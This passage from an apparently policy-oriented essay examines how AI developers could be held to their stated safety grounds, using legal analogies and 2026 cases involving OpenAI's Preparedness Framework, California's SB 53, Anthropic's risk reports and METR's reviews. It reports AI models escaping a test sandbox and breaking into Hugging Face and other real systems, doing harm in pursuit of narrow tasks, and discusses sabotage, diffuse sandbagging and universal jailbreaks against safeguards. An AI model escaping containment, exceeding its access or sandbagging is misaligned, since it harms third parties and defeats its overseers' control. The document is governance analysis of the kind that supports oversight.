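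In the power-plant case, too, the court left the rule in force while the EPA reconsidered. Most of the electricity companies that had challenged the rule asked for this, because they had already paid for pollution controls and were recovering the cost. Leaving a decision in force avoids disruption, but it removes most of the pressure to fix the reasons. In *Rethinking the Administrative Remand Rule*, Sanders (2026) worries about remands that are likely to be meaningless or that allow harm to continue in the meantime, and notes that in most cases only the agency can appeal a remand. For an AI model, the equivalent choice would be whether customers can keep using it while the developer looks for a better argument. A short deadline would matter more for AI models than in most of these cases, because a model may be obsolete within 2.2 years.

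### How a trial differs from a safety review

A bill of particulars in a criminal case restricts the prosecution. If a judge excludes true evidence as a result, the error favours the accused, which criminal law is generally willing to accept. An AI developer is defending its own product, and if a reviewer excludes a true argument for its safety, the public may lose a useful model for a while. Applying the same rule to the developer's critics could do much more harm, because a tester who had listed six dangerous failures could not raise a seventh, just as the North Carolina solicitor could not raise a seventh customer. A version of the rule for AI should therefore restrict the developer's arguments but not evidence of danger.

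The contrast is less sharp in civil cases. In New York, a defendant who raises an affirmative defence (facts that would excuse it even if the plaintiff's story is true) generally has to give particulars of that defence, because it has the burden of proving it. A developer that had to show its model was safe would be in much the same position. In most places developers don't currently have that burden, so they could often do better by saying less.

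Trials also concern past events. Nothing anyone did in 1927 could change whether Wadford kept his customers' money in the spring of 1926, although new evidence might turn up. A model and its uses keep changing, so a statement that was accurate in March can be false in June without anyone having made a mistake or hidden anything. A variance would then often mean only that time had passed. Unlimited amendment would be too lenient, but a middle way could draw on New York's rule for injured plaintiffs. A developer could freely update the measurements behind a stated ground, such as a filter's error rate, but would need permission or a new decision to add a different ground.

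The largest difference is probably that a party in court faces an opponent and a judge. Defendants ask for particulars because they know what they need in order to prepare. Wadford and Ryan won because they objected when the prosecutor departed from the list, and a court had the power to order a new trial. The prejudice test also needs an opponent. Glaze could at least say which investigation his lawyer had abandoned, but it is much harder to say what millions of users, or a city's hospitals, would have done differently if a developer had described its safeguards correctly. The dissent report in OpenAI's training guidelines is only a partial substitute, because the company's own leaders decide how to respond to it.

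A prosecutor can leave the evidence out of a bill of particulars because the defence can question the witnesses at trial. Most safety documents are not followed by a hearing, so a statement of particulars for AI would have to come with the evidence, or with access for someone who can examine it. Otherwise, outsiders would know what the developer was relying on but could not check whether it was true.

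## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the California disclosure law

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of skipping a safeguard that its own safety framework required. A California law, SB 53, had taken effect on January 1 and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Midas was therefore accusing OpenAI of breaking the law, and the argument depended on one line in a table.

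### The rating and the safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model rates High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High because OpenAI could not rule out that it met this definition. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. It completed 80 per cent of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for the previous Codex model. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity.

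The framework attaches several requirements to that rating. Two concern theft of the model and misuse by customers. Another applies when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale, and concerns misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length but had less to say about safeguards against misalignment. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document justifying its safeguards. It then added a note saying that it had recently realised the framework was "ambiguous", because readers might think that every model with a High cyber rating needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy.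 A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Midas argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

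### Testing the two readings

| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex system card, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment" | The safeguards apply "when High cyber capability occurs “in conjunction with” long-range autonomy" |

The requirement in the framework has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI took the words "in conjunction with" from the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risk. There, OpenAI warned that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitors, and so weaken the company's ability to track every other danger. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the column of requirements is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and a model with only one of the two abilities would not pose that particular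 risk.

An appendix to the framework makes it hard to read the requirement as covering only models with long-range autonomy. It lists five claims OpenAI could use to show that it had dealt with misalignment, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. Under that reading, OpenAI could never make this claim about a model subject to the requirement. The list makes more sense if the requirement covers every model with a High cyber rating in large-scale internal use, and OpenAI can satisfy it by showing that the model cannot act alone. The appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence.

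OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked robust tests and thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. This was a problem on either reading, because OpenAI owed a Safeguards Report showing that the model lacked autonomy if Midas was right, and still had to know this before skipping the safeguards if its own reading was correct.

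The evidence was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, supports OpenAI's case. GPT-5.3-Codex did not finish any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, and it failed to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong. But government testers at the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that the model showed little deceptive behaviour but was better at sabotage than human experts, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on inability.

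Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability has to assume the model has it. He praised OpenAI for doing this for hacking, but it did the opposite for autonomy. The lack of a proper autonomy test is a poor reason to assume a reassuring result, though OpenAI could reply that it treated hacking differently because the model had passed actual hacking tests. The one proxy OpenAI named also weakened its argument, since the model scored 77 per cent on TerminalBench, up from 64 for its predecessor.

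Overall, Midas had the better reading of the text, but that does not mean GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. If the model really could not act alone for long, the rule was brittle and the missing safeguards may have made no difference.

The framework's weaknesses were visible well before February. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misalignment in internal deployment but thought the text too underspecified to be much of a commitment. OpenAI predicted in the November 2025 system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future", so it had more than two months to rewrite one line of the framework.

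### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, and handles risks from using models internally, but the law leaves the content of those policies to the developer.

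When it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer must also send a summary of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. As a result, the public cannot see the documents that would be most relevant to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

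The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception appears only in the subdivision on false statements, and the duty to comply has no similar exception. So if OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its own framework, it could lawfully say that it had complied and still have broken the law by leaving out the safeguards.

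Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A New York prosecutor, by contrast, must serve an amended bill of particulars on the defendant before it takes effect. OpenAI could apparently have changed the disputed line just before the release and told the public in March. Instead, it put a clarification in a system card and promised clearer wording in future versions. Whether the clarification was a material modification depends on what the original line meant. In *Ryan*, a Louisiana court enforced a written bill that nobody had withdrawn, and a court that took the same approach here would hold OpenAI to the April 2025 text.

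The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not delay the release even a day to avoid a fine of a few million dollars. He was also uneasy about punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them. A developer with a vaguer framework could have released the same model with the same safeguards and faced no accusation.

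SB 53 imposes two of the three senses of "binding". It requires developers to act as they have described, and it penalizes false statements. It does not impose confinement, so a developer accused of breaking the law may defend itself on any ground, including one it devised after the accusation.

Two other states have followed California. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might have caught the mismatch between OpenAI's table and its practice.

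### A more serious threshold

Five months after the release, OpenAI faced a similar argument about a more dangerous model. In July 2026, it was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model could hack with their usual safety filters off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

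In its framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

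Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted several experts who thought the models had probably reached the threshold. Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, thought so on a plain reading but admitted that the wording left room for dispute. Nobody could say whether the flaws in this attack covered "all severity levels", and the threshold might require something worse, such as deep control of a computer's operating system. The second route seems to fit the incident better, since nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new and the target well defended. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

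In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company had paused "some internal work" involving Astra until it could install stronger security controls. This pause may not meet the framework's requirement to halt "further development", though OpenAI could argue that it complied because the framework doesn't define that term. But specifying standards would not have been enough for OpenAI to resume, because the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

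The incident also weakened the argument that OpenAI had relied on in February. Johnston said that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. GPT-5.3-Codex was an older model, so the incident does not prove that it had the same ability, but OpenAI could hardly keep using the argument for that model's successors.

By then OpenAI had also moved its legal commitments to another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, which it names as its framework under SB 53. This document repeats the definition of Critical, under the name Tier 3, but omits the promise to halt development and the disputed line about internal deployment. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further than the law requires. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher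 of the Midas Project, had already criticised Anthropic for a similar split between a detailed voluntary policy and a thinner legal one. SB 53 still applies in part to the voluntary document, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### What the states did

In February, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune it would not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

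Officials responded much more strongly to the Hugging Face incident, though SB 53 was less useful to them than they might have expected. According to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report it. A reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED applies this exception to OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception of its own staff.

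On August 3, the attorneys general of fifteen states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control. They also cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If those reports are right, OpenAI would have had trouble relying on oversight in place of its argument about autonomy.

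Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that the change might be needed but would burden smaller competitors.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and his department announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public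 nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses it of deceptive safety claims. The department presented the suit as one over cybersecurity incidents, so the court may never rule on the February dispute.

### A reasonable basis at the time

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has an older rule that comes closer to holding a company to its grounds. In a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertisements for Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy, the commission decided that a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product when it makes the claim. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false and how easily the company could have tested it. The commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule. In general, a company cannot justify an unsupported claim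 with tests it runs afterwards.

Like the *Chenery* rule for agencies, the FTC rule concerns the basis the company had when it acted. If OpenAI had built a good test of autonomy in March and GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no autonomy on it, the result would have been reassuring, but it would not normally have supplied the basis for a claim made in February. However, the FTC rule does not require a company to publish its basis, and the company can choose among all the evidence in its files from that time.

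Careful wording also helps the company. OpenAI said that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which is a weaker claim than saying the model lacked it, and a few weak proxy tests may be a reasonable basis for that claim. The commission can consider the impression the words leave, not just their literal meaning. It would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, who may not care much about how OpenAI's staff use a model internally.

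The FTC opened a new inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentioned reports at the end of September that the inquiry was likely to escalate. In October, CBS News reported that the commission had confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

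### What a statement of particulars would have settled

If OpenAI had published a binding list with GPT-5.3-Codex, the entry for internal use might have read, "We rely on the model's inability to carry out a long attack without human direction, as shown by the following tests and scores." OpenAI did say something like this on the day of the release. Midas complained that the framework did not allow that ground without better evidence, not that the company had switched grounds after being caught. A list for one model would not have settled how to interpret a standing policy, but the employee filling in the tests and scores would have found before the release that OpenAI had no adequate test.

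Holding OpenAI to the grounds it had listed would have mattered more later. If an outside tester had shown in April that the model could work alone for days, OpenAI could not have answered that its monitoring had found few signs of misalignment, unless it had listed that as a separate ground. The system card mentions the monitoring evidence in passing, and it's unclear whether OpenAI was relying on it.

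A binding list would also have helped with a claim about misuse that got less attention. OpenAI accepted that people might find new universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests, but considered the risk small enough. Its main reasons were that such jailbreaks would be "challenging" to discover, that its monitors would still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. In the same card, it reported that the UK AI Security Institute had developed one in about ten hours. Given up to 200 attempts at each request, that jailbreak worked on about 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI's own red teams had spent 1,375 hours and found six that worked on every request in their test. If OpenAI had been obliged to say how many hours of expert work it meant by "challenging", readers could have compared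 that number with the institute's ten. OpenAI could then have defended the release by pointing to its monitoring and quick fixes, since it had listed both as reasons.

Companies can still dispute which models a numerical threshold covers. Gallagher describes a rule at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI similarly argued about which models needed misalignment safeguards. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships. OpenAI decided what its own table meant, and customers were using GPT-5.3-Codex before anyone outside the company could object.

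## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews by METR

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shown METR unpublished reports and internal data for its reviews, whereas the Midas Project had only published documents to rely on when it argued with OpenAI. In autumn 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. METR agreed with the first claim, but largely for a different reason from Anthropic's. It doubted the second, and Anthropic changed its position five days later.

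### The grounds for a "low" rating

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The report rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research might falsify the results. Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

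Anthropic gave four reasons. Its experience with earlier models and with training gave little cause to expect dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and tests had not found any. The model could not have undermined those tests. It also had limited ability to reason in hidden ways or to complete long tasks alone.

In August, Anthropic renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. The assessment focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2, which staff were using heavily to write software and generate training data.

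The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests the rating on eight claims. The labels on the right are not Anthropic's.

| Claim | Kind of ground |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little expected harm | Alignment |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Alignment |
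| 4. Unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts will do little expected harm | Alignment |
| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen | Completeness |
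| 8. There is little risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned | Deliberate tampering |

Claims 3 and 5 each have four parts. For claim 3, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the new models' training, and tests of their alignment. It considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, yet concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. That step is sound if the four grounds are fairly independent. But if earlier models had learned to behave well only when they recognised a test, Anthropic's good experience with them and the new models' good test results could both be misleading for the same reason.

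Under claim 5, Anthropic separates harm inside the company from harm through customers, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. It also separately addresses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks, such as safety experiments.

Anthropic spends about nine pages on capability, seventeen on alignment and ten on safeguards. Page counts are a crude guide to how heavily it relied on each, but it evidently did not regard the models' limited capability as its only important reason. It also lists ways its argument could fail, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

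The argument had changed considerably in six months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Mythos Preview, published in April between the two reports, organised the evidence under background expectations, the monitoring of training and the model's relevant capabilities. Each arrangement may have improved on the last, but an outsider checking whether Anthropic had dropped any of its grounds since February would have to match four claims to eight, with a differently organised document in between.

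### METR's reason for agreeing

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

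So Anthropic's conclusion may have been true while several of its stated grounds were weak. A parent might say that a toddler cannot get at the medicine because the cabinet is locked and too high to reach. If the lock is broken, the toddler still cannot get the medicine, but only until the child is tall enough to reach the cabinet.

Anthropic had described the same problem in February. It considered sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed their work. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight, it considered sabotage "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. So as models improve, the risk comes to depend on alignment and safeguards, the grounds that METR found weak.

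The capability ground is also getting harder to test. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This gives some support to claim 1, since a model that struggles with an open-ended research project would probably also struggle to run a long secret one. It is much weaker evidence about short harmful acts.

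Claude models had already committed several of those. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cyber evaluations. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

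In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into somebody else's system, but Anthropic did not know this when it published its February report on the model. The incident was far from catastrophic, and Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards for the test. However, the company had listed internal monitoring among its protections against sabotage, and it took the company about seven months to find the break-in.

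Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because a model can do harm in pursuit of a task without having a dangerous goal of its own. But in the letter Anthropic moved the blame away from alignment, one of the main grounds of the risk report.

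### What confinement would have done

If Anthropic had submitted its eight claims as a statement of particulars, and METR's findings had then come up in a regulator's review, the result would have depended on how Anthropic had said the claims were related.

If Anthropic had said that limited capability was enough by itself, it would win on that ground, and the regulator would not need to decide whether the safeguards worked. If it had said that every claim was necessary, it would lose as soon as one failed, although even its critics agreed that the risk was low. It would also lose if it had listed only alignment and safeguards, perhaps because they make a better impression than saying the model is not capable enough. Confinement to its stated grounds would then prevent it from adopting METR's reason.

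The argument resembles a multiplication of probabilities. A catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned in the relevant way, and gets past the safeguards. In an invented example, a company puts these chances at 5, 10 and 20 per cent, each assuming the previous conditions hold, for a total risk of 0.1 per cent. A reviewer who accepted the 5 per cent but raised the other two figures to 50 and 60 per cent would get 1.5 per cent. Each might call its own estimate "low". If the next model had a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough and the other figures stayed the same, the company's estimate would rise to 1 per cent and the reviewer's to 15 per cent.

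A useful statement would therefore have to record how much its conclusion depends on each ground. Anthropic could have written, "We rely mainly on the limits of these models, and would not call the risk low without them." Saying so would have had no drawback in July, but when a more capable model arrived, Anthropic would have had to adopt a new argument openly, as an agency must under the *Chenery* rule.

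The regulator would also have to decide what METR had established. METR showed that Anthropic had not given good enough reasons to trust the safeguards, but it did not show that they would fail. If the developer bears the burden of proof, an unsupported claim fails just as a false one does, but if the challenger bears it, Anthropic could keep relying on all eight claims.

Biological weapons are a clearer example of a failed ground. In February, Anthropic listed classifiers that screen requests in real time among its protections against people with few resources making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. By August it had found an eleven-month gap in that screening. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, calls the result "a quiet retroactive downgrade", though the rating stayed within "low". A statement that the classifiers screened all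 relevant traffic would have been false, and an auditor with the logs could have shown this. Under confinement, Anthropic could still have relied on the other protections it named in February, such as its search for widely available jailbreaks, but not on any it thought of after finding the gap.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Anthropic also assesses the risk that AI will speed up research so much that people lose control of the results or whoever has the AI gains too much power. In February it rated this risk "very low", mainly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all the work involved. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

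Anthropic updated the threshold before its August report to "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". According to a story on the investor site Webull, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, so the models did not meet the threshold for extra safeguards. It rated the risk "low" but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (scores no longer rose as models improved).

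Nobody can read the pace of research off a dial. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer it from the amount of code Anthropic produced in the second quarter of 2026, and concluded that AI had plausibly more than doubled its researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. The reasoning starts from a simple limit. Suppose every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work used to take a share *s* of the time. If AI makes coding *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

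1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If *s* is one half and coding becomes eight times faster, projects go about 1.8 times faster. Even with instant coding, projects would go at most twice as fast, and the company would produce at most twice as much code. If its code output rises by much more than that, one of the assumptions must be wrong. AI may be speeding up the other work too, which would suggest a large acceleration, or staff may be writing code they previously wouldn't have thought worth writing. One commenter described the second situation, in which easier coding allowed more product ideas to be tested but good ideas turned up about as often as before.

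METR's two documents of November 5 drew on much better evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

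METR's estimate does not translate directly into Anthropic's threshold. Some of the speed-up had other causes, perhaps including more computing power, so AI contributed less than the total. But researchers already had some help from AI during METR's comparison period, so the speed-up relative to a time before AI assistance would be larger. METR also measured how quickly models improve at certain tasks, which is only part of research progress. "Plausible" seems about right, and it's hard to see how Anthropic could have been confident of the opposite in August.

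On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes such a speed-up or expects one, so under that wording its August denial covered both. Anthropic now conceded that it expected a speed-up, but METR's doubts about the July models concerned what had already happened.

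This may not be evasive. AI changes enough in three months that a company can honestly expect in November what it did not expect in August. But the new ground let Anthropic change its answer without saying whether the old one had been wrong. A statement of particulars with separate entries for observed and expected acceleration would have required Anthropic to amend the second entry and then either defend or amend the first.

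### What a securities filing binds a company to

Anthropic made the concession in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy those shares can sue if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or omitted a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. The company does not have this defense, so honesty and care do not protect it as they can under SB 53.

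A statement of expectation is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Congress gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but not over those made in an initial public offering.

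*Omnicare* brings securities law close to requiring a company to disclose the grounds for its opinions. If Anthropic had clear measurements showing that AI had already doubled the company's pace, it might have misled investors by telling them that it relied only on expectations. Nothing public shows that it had such measurements. METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

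In a lawsuit, Anthropic could still defend the sentence with any evidence that it was true, not just the grounds in its filing. The filing also does not require the company to slow its research. Only investors can sue under section 11, and only for money they lost on the shares, so a member of the public who worried about runaway research would have no claim. The FTC's inquiry into AI developers could cover some misleading safety claims on behalf of consumers.

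A registration statement also gives a company more reason to disclose dangers than a risk report does. In the risk report, Anthropic argued that its activities were acceptable, and each alarming fact made that harder to argue. A warning in the S-1 protects the company, because investors cannot easily complain about a danger it disclosed. This may help explain why the admission appeared first in the S-1, although METR's documents had come out only five days before and may have prompted it. Lawyers tend to include too many of these protective warnings, so a prospectus is better evidence of what a company fears than of how likely the company thinks those dangers are.

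### The promise to pause

Meeting the threshold in November did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, but version 3 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told Calvin that the change was necessary for flexibility. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei also explained that Anthropic's strategy is to start a "race to the top" by showing that developers can build AI responsibly, and argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Anthropic makes a related argument in its February risk report. It distinguishes the risk it adds to what other developers already impose from the risk there would be if all of them behaved as it does. It concludes that continuing is worthwhile because it keeps the company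 in a position to do a number of beneficial things. On this reasoning, a company that pauses alone gives up its influence while its competitors continue.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would be expensive, and outsiders can't rely on it much if the company can withdraw it at that point. But a developer can slow down without having promised to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

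A list of grounds for one model would not have preserved the promise, because a commitment to pause is a duty to act, not a reason for thinking a model safe. But a commitment can also serve as such a reason. If Anthropic had written that a model was safe to keep developing partly because the company would stop at a certain threshold, dropping the promise would have removed a stated ground, and everyone relying on the statement would have known that the argument needed repair.

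### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's access has grown, though the terms have differed from one review to the next.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | All the text that Anthropic redacted from its own report | Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions |
| Misalignment section, October 20, 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
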